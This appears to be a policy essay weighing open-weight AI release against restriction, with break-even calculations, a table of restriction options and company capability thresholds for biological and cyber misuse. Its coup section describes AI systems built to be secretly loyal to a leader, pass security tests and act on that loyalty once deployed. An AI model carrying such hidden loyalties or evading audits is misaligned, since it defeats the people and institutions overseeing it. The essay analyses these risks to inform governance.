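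Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful precedent, but a weak comparison. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling them took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that this control was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Copying a model file requires no comparably scarce material. Training a much better model, however, requires large numbers of advanced chips, so governments have a better chance of preventing its development than of removing a model that has already been released.

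All of this makes Alexander's argument much stronger as advice to campaigners than as a justification for a release. His main premise is that early political action has large downsides and would probably fail, but a developer can withhold its own weights without any political action. A developer that publishes on the grounds that a ban will follow the first deaths is relying on other people's deaths to correct its mistake, and the correction won't reach the copies it has already given away.

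### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on October 15, 2026, is an attempt to describe the first big attack before it happens. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Its authors include Juelich and Stephen Casper, whose work on open-weight safeguards came up earlier. Casper told Pazzanese that a major event means a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. He and his colleagues took these figures from thresholds in existing AI laws.

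Casper described two expectations that bear on whether a warning will come. The first is that the attack will be biological, chemical or cyber, the kinds that companies and government testers already watch for. Damage from hacking could pass the billion-dollar mark without killing anyone, so the first major event might be expensive but survivable. That would fit Alexander's argument. But it would be little evidence about biological risk, and a government could respond by improving computer security and leaving biological design tools alone. If it instead banned strong open-weight chatbots because of their hacking ability, the ban would also limit the biological help they give.

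Alexander also thinks the event will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. If a closed model is the cause, the obvious response is to tighten safeguards on closed models, and open weights might escape attention. So even a loud warning might not lead to the restriction he predicts.

Casper hopes that the study will help prevent the first event or, failing that, help people prevent a second and third. Preventing later events would require time to learn from the first. His definition covers everything from 51 serious injuries to a pandemic, so the first major event could be a warning or the catastrophe that a warning was supposed to prevent.

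## Weigh the power that restriction gives to a few

Keeping a dangerous model's weights private leaves the capability with the developer and anyone the developer or its government lets in. This looks like the cautious choice, since defences may come too late and a warning may not come at all, but it adds to power concentration, meaning control over AI, and through it over people, by a few companies, officials or states. Whoever decides has to weigh that added control as well as the attacks that a release would add.

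### From dependence to a coup

The mildest result is that everyone else depends on a few suppliers, who set the prices and rules. This becomes more than an ordinary competition problem once the same suppliers serve most hospitals, schools and newspapers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) warns that if people get most of their information through a secret model, whoever controls it can shape their beliefs and censor at will.

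Dependence on a few companies also gives officials more control over who can use the best models. Officials can press three or four companies much more easily than they can control millions of downloaded copies, and they may not need a new law to apply that pressure. They could steer the best models towards friendly firms, or away from a university that criticises them, and those who lose out might never learn why.

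The worst case is a seizure of power. A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, and it fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, pass every security test, and act on that loyalty once the military has deployed them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gather power until a coup succeeds.

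Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of an AI-backed coup, because there are no past cases to count. But nobody can reliably estimate the risk of AI-assisted mass killing either, and it would be inconsistent to plan for one and dismiss the other as speculation. An AI-backed regime might also last a long time, because dictatorships sometimes fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and machines that obey one person would fire.

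### Howard's argument for openness

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, was answering a 2023 white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. It proposed safety standards for the strongest models and possibly licences to deploy or develop them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A strong model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm.
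2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore let the public use only a narrow hosted service.
3. The few people with the full model can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build a better one, so their advantage keeps growing.
4. Everybody who wants power then tries to get the full model too, by paying to train one, by theft or blackmail, or by taking a job at a company or agency that controls one.
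5. The winners could become more powerful than any state, and a board that decides who gets a licence might be the most powerful group of all.

Howard would regulate what people do with models and leave development alone. He would make people liable for the harm they cause, require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect chemical laboratories and DNA printers directly. He admits that this is a big job, but says it is much smaller and less intrusive than policing all the world's computers.

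The most convincing part of this concern is the growing advantage of people with the full model. In a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) quotes, Howard complained that Anthropic, which he called the current top lab, was using its best model for frontier AI research and trying to stop others from doing so. Howard doesn't want AI research to slow down, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should make sure its own staff can't use that model to get further ahead. His proposal would bind the company doing the restricting, which few proposals for restriction do.

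The step about guarantees is weaker. Regulators approve cars and medicines without a guarantee that nobody will die, and a release test could likewise be based on how much risk a model adds. Howard also expects criminals and hostile states to get the closed models anyway, so that restriction disarms only honest people. He may be right, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025.

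### Resilience in place of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reach a similar conclusion with a calmer argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "non-proliferation" to mean limiting how many people can get powerful AI, whether by export controls, licences or a ban on open weights. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

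One of their reasons is that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone planning an email fraud might ask for a summary of a stranger's social media page and then for a persuasive message, and a marketing department might ask for the same things. Filters on incoming email and better security training stop the fraud more reliably than a model's refusal does. They say the same of biological weapons, and would put the defences where people buy materials and order DNA.

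They also think non-proliferation is brittle. It puts most of the defence at one point, so a single leak of a model's weights could undo years of effort. It leaves many applications relying on the same few models, much as the worms of the 2000s spread because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. And it lets only a few companies' researchers see deeply enough into the best models to study their safety. (The remedy for sameness is to have many developers, though, and publishing weights helps with that only indirectly. A thousand businesses running copies of Kimi K3 all have Kimi K3's flaws.)

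Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend such releases for now, while staying ready to change course.

They argue that terrorists will find some use for language models, but that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because so much information is already online. This holds only if models add little to what the web provides. That has to be tested by experiment for each model, and Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to settle the question even for the models of 2025. They are right that screening and disease monitoring work against any attacker, with or without AI, but most of those defences don't yet exist on the necessary scale.

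The two make a similar point in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and funders to work together, which the American federal government does badly, whereas an order to a few companies needs one signature. This explains why officials neglect resilience, but it also weakens the case for relying on it, because a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to consider the defences that exist at the time.

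Their most basic objection is to the arithmetic. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate the odds of a hand, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes, so forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Policymakers should therefore prefer measures that people with very different values can accept and that do little damage if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

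This is a fair warning about any single estimate, including the 14 attempts used earlier. But publishing a model also depends on a guess that the danger is small. Publishing does badly by their own standard, because nobody can correct the mistake if that guess is wrong. One company's temporary decision to hold back one model does much better by that standard, but a permanent licensing board does not.

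### The reply from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also fear concentrated power, but they don't think open weights are the solution. They would spread a technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and can cause a catastrophe. They put biology in the restricted group because a virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. So they propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. They are nearly as pessimistic about attacks on power and water systems, whose operators may leave software unpatched for years.

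They equally oppose a single government project that tries to build superintelligence first, because rival states would probably sabotage it rather than submit. They want several responsible states to hold advanced AI and keep each other in check. They also suggest giving every citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could use or rent out. People would then keep some leverage over the economy, as workers do now because they can refuse to work.

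Rivalry between states protects one country from another, but it does little for citizens whose own government turns on them, the danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. The computing keys address that danger more directly, though a government planning a coup could stop honouring them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a better argument than Howard about whether terrorists should be able to download a model with an expert virologist's skills. A single person could use such a model to spread a contagious disease, even though most people would surely use strong models to create and protect, as Howard argues.

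### Who chose in 2026

The worry that officials would decide who gets the best AI was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when American policy supplied some evidence for it. President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text and feared it would slow the American lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He signed a version on June 2 without a ceremony.

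Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other selected partners get it, and can work with officials to pick those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

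The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but backed by a substantial government apparatus. A hospital that failed to become a trusted partner would have no way to see the test, learn why others got in or appeal. The order does tell agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI security tools, so its aim isn't simply to favour the powerful.

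Within days, the government took stricter measures under separate export powers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The government relented at the end of the month after weeks of negotiation, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

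In that July report, two unnamed people told CNBC that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One of them said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this and said companies alone decide when and how widely to release. That denial is hard to reconcile with events in June, when OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting new models to trusted partners at the government's request, and Anthropic turned off two models because of an official letter.

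Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay describes three features that make a government intervention extraordinary. It acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal rulemaking process. The June directive seems to have had all three. A company that declines to publish its own weights also acts on anticipated harm, but it doesn't compel anyone or bypass a legislature. Their argument therefore applies much more strongly to governments than to developers.

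*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the testing framework, who said it would cover the top products of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that a technology strategy published later in August named 15 critical areas but did not mention open weights in its 24 pages.

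This is nearly backwards as a way of preventing misuse. The government asked for early access to models that a company can still repair or withdraw, but exempted open-weight models, which nobody can recall or reliably fix once they are published. The exemption made some sense in August, because open-weight models trailed closed ones and so added less risk. It will make less sense whenever a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that leads all others in biology, a capability the framework doesn't test for anyway.

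### How much open weights protect

The events of June also show the main advantage of open weights, which is that users keep their access. When Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5, any business that ran an open-weight model on its own machines kept working. A newspaper or an opposition party could likewise keep using a downloaded model after a government had ordered every hosted service to cut it off. Published weights also let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, which is much harder through a company's website. A closed model can't easily match these substantial benefits.

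Open weights, though, protect less against a coup than their supporters hope. Running a model takes chips, so two groups with the same model can have very different power. If a government can run a million copies and a citizens' group can afford a thousand, the government gets a thousand times as much work done. Retraining a model to improve it takes even more computing power. Publishing weights doesn't narrow this gap unless the group can also rent chips from a company that the government doesn't control.

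The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, recently by anywhere from about two months in general ability to seven in hacking. A coup can be over in days, so a two-month lead would be enough for a group with exclusive access to the newest model. Open weights elsewhere wouldn't prevent a president from replacing soldiers with obedient machines, or show that a closed military system had no hidden loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse by insiders, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. None of these measures requires releasing the weights of a model with a virologist's skills.

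Users of open weights also depend on the few companies, such as Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek, that can afford to train a leading model and are willing to publish it. Nobody can take away the model a user already has, but any of those companies could stop publishing its successors, and the old model would fall further behind each month.

Konwinski (2026) comes closer to the underlying problem in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He takes the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, and he expressly rejects openness at all costs. A commons would supply the computing power and staff that downloading a model does not provide. It would also need fair rules for deciding whom to admit.

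### One capability or the whole model

The danger of concentrated power depends heavily on what a developer withholds. Suppose there is a 2% chance over ten years that a small group uses AI to entrench itself, and that the chance would be 2.2% if nobody published the weights of strong models. Publishing them therefore lowers the chance by 0.2 percentage points. If ability in virology accounts for a hundredth of that reduction, withholding it alone raises the chance to 2.002%. These figures are only illustrations, but even if virology mattered ten times more, the chance would be 2.02%.

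Restricting knowledge of dangerous viruses probably gives the few who keep it little power to rule others, because they couldn't confine a contagious disease to their opponents. Scientists outside the approved circle lose the most, especially in countries that would have to ask a foreign company for help with a vaccine. A fair system of vetting can reduce this harm.

Hacking is different because the ability to break into phones and computers is itself a form of political power. A government that alone had the best hacking model could read its critics' messages and disable their websites, and its critics would need a comparable model to find the security holes first. Restricting hacking capabilities therefore gives much more power to the few who keep them than restricting biological capabilities does, while each successful misuse usually does less harm than a pandemic. Both are reasons to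 require a stronger justification for restricting hacking than for restricting biology.

Whether a developer can withhold only one ability is partly a technical question. If it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, it can publish a model that lacks that ability. Otherwise it has to withhold the whole model, which gives more power to the few who have access.

It also matters how long the restriction lasts. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $300 million to train today would cost about $300,000 in five years. A company that withholds one model therefore gradually loses its advantage, but a rule that the newest models must always stay closed renews the advantage with each generation. Kembery warns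 that rules based on the size of the training run will miss small models, and that over-regulation based on scarce evidence can also centralise power.

Narrow rules also tend to widen. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. Congress later passed a version limited to people who knowingly helped a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan, who tell this story, ask anyone proposing restrictions on AI to specify where the restrictions would stop. A limit for biology could name the ability and the amount of uplift that triggers withholding, so that officials can't later stretch it to cover political speech or ordinary chemistry.

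### Seven ways to restrict a model

There are other options besides publishing the weights and locking them away. The table compares seven arrangements by who would hold the power and what danger would remain. Full closure here means that nobody outside the developer, or perhaps its government, can use the model at all.

| Restriction | Who decides | Who can object | Misuse risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
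| Delay | The developer | Nobody, unless the developer has published its reasons and an end date | The full risk on release, less whatever defenders have built by then |
| Vetted access for researchers | The developer, perhaps with officials | Rejected applicants, usually only to the developer | Insiders, impostors and stolen accounts |
| Hosted access with a right of appeal | The developer, then an independent reviewer | Anyone whom the developer refuses or bans | Jailbreaks and stolen weights |
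| Tiered release | Testers who apply a published standard | Developers, and outsiders able to repeat the tests | Abilities that the tests miss, and later improvements to published models |
| Joint control by several states | Member governments | Other members, and citizens only through their governments | A leak from any member, and members' own weapons programmes |
| Export controls | One government | Companies that need a licence, sometimes in court | Attackers at home, foreign developers and copies already public |
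| Full closure | The developer's leaders or the state | Nobody outside | Insiders and theft |

A delay gives the developer the least lasting power, as long as it actually ends. Vetted access in biology excludes nearly all untrained people acting alone, but the few attackers left would be unusually capable. Any vetting scheme would probably have approved Bruce Ivins, the apparent sender of the anthrax letters, so monitoring has to continue after someone is granted access. Vetting also lets the developer decide who counts as a scientist, and it may favour famous universities over unknown laboratories.

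A right of appeal deals with that problem more directly than anything else in the table. A company often can't explain a refusal fully without showing attackers how to avoid the next one. An independent reviewer could see the evidence in confidence and order the company to restore access. To be effective, the reviewer would need a deadline and a budget that the company doesn't control, and would have to publish how often it overturned decisions. Such a reviewer would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June, when the order came from the government, so officials' decisions would have to be open to appeal as well.

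Under tiered release, a developer gives wider access to models that carry less risk and publishes the weights only when the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes a version of this. They found no common standard for such decisions in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous. Outsiders also had no way to check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Meta, for example, published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its framework. Tiered release would shift some power from individual companies to whoever writes the tests for each tier.

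Joint control spreads power more widely but makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose five states share a model, each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse it, and any use needs three votes. The chance that at least three want to abuse it is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one state had sole control. But if each state also holds a copy and has an independent 10% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 41%. Keeping a single copy reduces that risk, but the host country may then be tempted to abuse the model on its own. The states' motives may also not be independent, especially if they are close allies. Their own weapons laboratories would be among the first users.

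Export controls leave the decision to one government, usually with little outside review. Khawam argues that they can work at the right chokepoints but can't restore control over weights that a developer has already published. The United States once applied export controls to encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. That precedent is a reason for caution about restricting software in general, but it is a weaker reason in the case of a model that can help start a pandemic, since encryption protects far more people than it endangers.

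Keeping a model fully closed carries the least risk of misuse by outsiders but gives insiders the most power. It also comes closest to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. A government or company that chose it would need outside auditors and, as Howard suggests, limits on how its own staff use the model.

For a model that is especially dangerous in virology, the best of the seven options seems to be hosting with a right of appeal and quick approval for real laboratories. This keeps the dangerous capability off strangers' computers and gives people who are wrongly refused access someone other than the company to turn to. If the danger is in hacking, too many legitimate defenders need the model for a company to vet them all, so a short delay before release while they repair their systems is easier to justify than permanent hosting.

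### A test that no open model can pass

Supporters of open weights worry most that a safety test would amount to a ban. Howard argued in 2023 that an open model could never offer the same guarantee as an identical closed model that had been approved, because anybody can retrain the open one for any purpose. The white paper he was criticising had suggested holding back dangerous capabilities until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible", and he thought an open-weight frontier model could never meet this condition.

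He is right about any test that relies on safeguards. If a model passes only when its developer can stop people from misusing it, every open-weight model fails, including harmless ones. *Beyond the Binary* comes close to this problem when it proposes that developers provide credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. On a strict reading, a developer that has given up control can never provide that evidence.

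A test can measure what an attacker could do with a model after removing its safeguards. An open-weight model can pass if it isn't too dangerous without them, as OpenAI's gpt-oss roughly did in the company's worst-case test before release. Developers could test closed models the same way, counting only the safeguards that attackers fail to defeat. Closed models would then pass more often because their hosts stop some attackers, not because the rules favour them.

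This reply works best while models can have strong general ability without dangerous ability. If every model good enough to be a useful scientific assistant could also coach a novice through making a virus, the rule would amount to a ban on the strongest open-weight models, and its supporters should admit that. They could still justify the ban for biology by pointing to the possible deaths. For hacking, general and dangerous ability may overlap sooner, and the case for a ban is weaker because people defending computer systems need the same ability.

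Whether the test is a disguised ban also depends on how officials run it. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a developer that failed it might not learn what to change. It would be fairer for officials to publish the pass mark and the general kind of task, keep only the hazardous details secret, and let an independent laboratory repeat the test. They would also have to revise the pass mark as defences improve. Otherwise a model that failed when vaccines took a year to develop would still fail when they took a month.

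## Set the capability level at which release should stop

Setting the pass mark for a release test means comparing the additional deaths a release would cause with the harm restriction would do. The result changes as models become more capable, so it helps to define some capability levels first.

### Four levels of help

The levels below describe how a model helps an attacker after someone has removed its safeguards, because an open release lets people remove them. The last three columns give the nearest threshold in each company's published policy on chemical and biological weapons.

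| Level | Help to an attacker | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No more than a web search | None | Tier 1 | None |
| Novice | Real help to novices with known dangers | "Non-novel" weapons | Tier 2 | Tracked level, or critical level if the added harm is severe |
| Tutor | As much help as an expert tutor at every stage | "Non-novel" weapons | Tier 2 | Critical level |
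| Catastrophe | Lets a small group cause harm beyond any natural outbreak | "Novel" weapons | Tier 3 | No separate level |

No company has a separate threshold for the tutor level. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 include information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts", so the tier ranges from modest help to something close to a private tutor. The difference matters because a model that helps only with the easier stages of a project might double an attacker's chance of success, while one that also gets the attacker through the hardest stage might multiply it by ten.

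The companies' top thresholds are a little below the catastrophe level. Anthropic's covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, and natural outbreaks such as the 1918 influenza have killed more people than COVID-19.

### What each threshold triggers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such a model, Anthropic maintains filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security measures. A model crosses the novel threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, would otherwise have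 to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people. Anthropic then extends its protections to more kinds of use and recommends ways for policymakers to detect and respond to the threat. Anthropic revised the novel threshold in May 2026 to track the danger better, so the definitions are still changing.

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A Tier 3 model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds the level it accepts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the same rule to models rated "High" or "Critical", and also requires safeguards during development for "Critical" models.

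Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one critical level for these weapons. A model reaches it by helping attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower, tracked level covers significant but not severe harm. At either level, Google assesses the remaining risk before an external release. At the critical level, it also writes a formal safety case and recommends a security standard for the weights.

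Google is the most explicit of the three about publishing weights. It can accept a lower security standard if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. But a model past a threshold must also have safeguards that reduce risk to an acceptable level. Google could hardly show this for an open-weight model except by citing equally capable models with weak safeguards, which its framework allows as evidence.

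Anthropic recommends that every developer at the non-novel threshold make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation covers theft and not publication, but a model whose weights are too dangerous to be stolen is also too dangerous to release openly. OpenAI adjusts its safeguards to the way it distributes a model. For gpt-oss, it tested whether a maliciously retrained version would reach the "High" capability level.

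These thresholds mostly tell a company when to add safeguards to a hosted model. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for hosted models, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. A company cannot withdraw published weights, so a threshold designed for hosting is too lenient for publication.

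Tse and colleagues propose three risk zones for deciding how to publish a model. In the green zone, risk stays acceptable even if somebody maliciously retrains the model, so the developer publishes it. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, gives access to vetted users, or hosts it while evaluating the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. Tse and colleagues also suggest that models well below the best closed ones need only light checks. That seems like a mistake for biology, because if the best closed models reached the catastrophe level, a model well behind them could still be a very good tutor.

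All three companies measure how much a model helps against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example for its novel threshold. A fixed baseline catches many small increases that add up over time, but crossing one of these thresholds doesn't show how much a developer's own release would add today.

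### The break-even calculation

For any period, say ten years, the two costs are:

cost of release = attackers × added chance of success × deaths per success × share that gets past defences

cost of restriction = added chance of entrenched power × how bad that would be

Entrenched power here means that a small group uses AI to make its rule nearly permanent. To compare the two harms, someone has to say how many deaths would be as bad as that outcome. Many people will dislike doing that, but anyone who makes the decision implies a figure anyway, and it's better to write it down.

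The break-even level is the added chance of success per attacker at which the two costs are equal:

break-even = (added chance of entrenched power × badness) ÷ (attackers × deaths per success × share that gets past defences)

Suppose there are ten attackers and no defences, and restricting release adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an outcome as bad as a billion deaths. Restriction then does harm equivalent to 10 million expected deaths. If each successful attack would kill ten million people, release does the same expected harm when the model adds 10 percentage points to each attacker's chance of success, because that adds one expected success across the ten attackers. If one success would kill a billion, the threshold is 0.1 points, because the ten attackers would together add about 1 percentage point to the chance of a billion deaths.

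The formula counts every success separately, which works badly when several successes are likely. With ten attackers at 10% each, there is a 35% chance none succeeds and a 26% chance two or more do. If the emergency measures after the first attack stopped all the later ones, a release could never cause more than ten million deaths in this example, so it could never be worse than restriction.

It also leaves out the ordinary benefits that open weights provide and a hosted version would not. If losing them were as bad as a million deaths, the harm from restriction would be equivalent to 11 million deaths instead of 10 million, and the break-even level would rise from 10% to 11%.

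### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes only one input of the ten-million-death example. The smallest and largest numbers of attackers are the earlier low and high estimates.

| Input (starting value) | Changed to | Break-even | Changed to | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers (10) | 0.6 | Never reached | 400 | 0.25% |
| Deaths per success (10 million) | 1 million | 100% | 1 billion | 0.1% |
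| Share that gets past defences (all) | A tenth | 100% | Half | 20% |
| Added chance of entrenched power (1 point) | 0.02 points | 0.2% | 5 points | 50% |
| Badness of entrenched power (1 billion deaths) | 100 million | 1% | 8 billion | 80% |

Deaths per successful attack and the number of attackers affect the answer most. The added chance of entrenched power is the easiest input to get wrong, because it depends on what the developer withholds. One percentage point might be a fair guess for a permanent ban on all strong open-weight models, though the earlier illustration used only 0.2 points. Withholding only knowledge of dangerous viruses would probably add far less, and the higher of the two figures used for it was 0.02 points.

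A short lead time lowers the stakes of the decision but hardly changes the break-even level. If another developer will publish an equivalent model in four months, withholding this one prevents only four months of attacks and adds only four months of concentrated power, so the benefit and the harm of withholding shrink together.

If each of the five inputs is typically wrong by a factor of three, in either direction and independently, the break-even level is typically wrong by a factor of about twelve. When the calculation gives 10%, the true level could be anywhere from under 1% to higher than any model could reach. The calculation is therefore too imprecise to distinguish a model that adds 5 points from one that adds 8, but it can still distinguish the four levels, which differ by much more.

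### What experts expected

Forecasts offer a rough check on estimates of the attackers and their chances of success. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Even with that AI capability, the forecast fell back to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

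Most of the experts expected models to need until after 2030 to match the virologists, but SecureBio's tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it, so the 1.5% forecast already applied. That figure may be too high, because the experts answered before Active Site found that models of that generation gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory, or too low, because models have improved a great deal since then.

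The rise of 1.2 percentage points, or 0.012 epidemics a year, is close to the 0.014 added successes a year in the earlier illustration, which used the middle estimate and a model that doubled each attacker's chance of success. The agreement is partly luck, since the middle estimate rests on guesses and a human-caused epidemic can also start with a laboratory accident. Still, the illustration is not far more alarming than the experts' estimates.

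Safeguards and screening together removed 1.1 of the 1.2 points. An open release keeps only the screening, and the combined figure does not show how much screening would remove alone.

### Where the lines fall

The next table gives rough numbers for the four levels over ten years with no defences. It uses the middle estimate of 14 attackers, except at the catastrophe level, where it includes only the 1.4 with laboratory training. The added chances and the numbers of deaths are assumptions.

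| Level | Attackers | Added chance | Deaths per success | Expected deaths from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14 | None | 10 million | None |
| Novice | 14 | 1 point | 10 million | 1.4 million |
| Tutor | 14 | 9 points | 10 million | 12.6 million |
| Catastrophe | 1.4 | 10 points | 500 million | 70 million |

If entrenched power is as bad as a billion deaths, withholding only the dangerous biology does as much expected harm as 200,000 deaths, because it raises the chance of entrenched power by 0.02 percentage points. Keeping every strong model closed raises that chance by 0.2 points, equivalent to 2 million deaths. At the novice level, the danger justifies withholding the dangerous biology and publishing the rest, but not closing strong models altogether. At the tutor level it justifies both, so a developer that can't remove the ability from a tutor-level model should keep the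 whole model closed. Even someone who thinks closing strong models adds a full percentage point, equivalent to 10 million deaths, should be roughly undecided at the tutor level.

These lines depend heavily on the assumption that a successful attack would kill ten million people. If it killed one million, a release at the novice level would cause 140,000 deaths and one at the tutor level 1.26 million, so both lines would move up by one level. A developer who wants to publish a tutor-level model therefore has to argue that the diseases it helps with could not kill many millions, which seems to me a hard case to make for contagious ones.

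Hacking gives a very different result. Suppose that 10,000 attackers use a model and each successful attack kills 100 people. Even if every attacker would fail without the model and succeed with it, the release would cause a million deaths, half as many as closing every strong model would. The attacks would also cause financial losses, and one on a power grid could kill far more than 100 people. But the comparison again favours a short delay for hacking over a permanent limit.

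### Three rules for deciding

At least three rules can turn the estimates into a decision about release. Under an expected-value rule, the decision-maker chooses whichever option has the lower expected cost. Google's clause on open release is a rule of this kind, though it gives no numbers. A fixed ceiling rules out any release that adds more than a set amount of risk, whatever its benefits. Tse and colleagues' red zone works this way, as does OpenAI's refusal to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. The third rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't publish until it has shown that the risk is low enough. This resembles the strong argument that Anthropic asks for.

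Active Site estimated that models made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task, with a range reaching 2.62. Applying the rules to this estimate shows how much they can differ. Suppose, generously, that the same ratio applied to an attacker with a 1% chance of success, and that the alternative was to close every strong model.

- Under expected value, the model adds 0.42 points, and 14 attackers give about 590,000 expected deaths. That is less than 2 million, so the developer publishes.
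- Suppose the ceiling is 1 added percentage point on the chance of at least one success in ten years. The model adds about 5 points, so the developer does not publish.
- With the burden on the developer, the top of the range is what counts. A ratio of 2.62 adds 1.62 points, or about 2.3 million expected deaths, so the developer does not publish unless a larger trial narrows the range.

Expected value uses all the information, but a developer who wants to publish can choose convenient guesses. A ceiling is easier to check and, if it applies to the total since a fixed date, keeps small increases from adding up. But it ignores benefits, so it would block a model that saved ten times as many people as it endangered.

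The burden of proof goes to the developer, which can best meet it because it has the model before anyone else and can afford a trial that costs a couple of million dollars. Without this rule, a developer that never tests its model has no evidence of danger and so looks safe. But nobody can prove a model harmless. OpenAI admits in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its own assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict misuse. A rule that demanded certainty would block every model above the search level.

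Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. For published weights, waiting is the riskier mistake because a release can't be undone. I would therefore put the burden of proof on the releaser, specify the required trial in advance, and use the break-even level as the pass mark. For example, the top of the trial's range might have to fall below break-even. But when a government wants to force someone else to withhold a model, the government should carry the burden, because its power to do so is part of the danger of restricting release.

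### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

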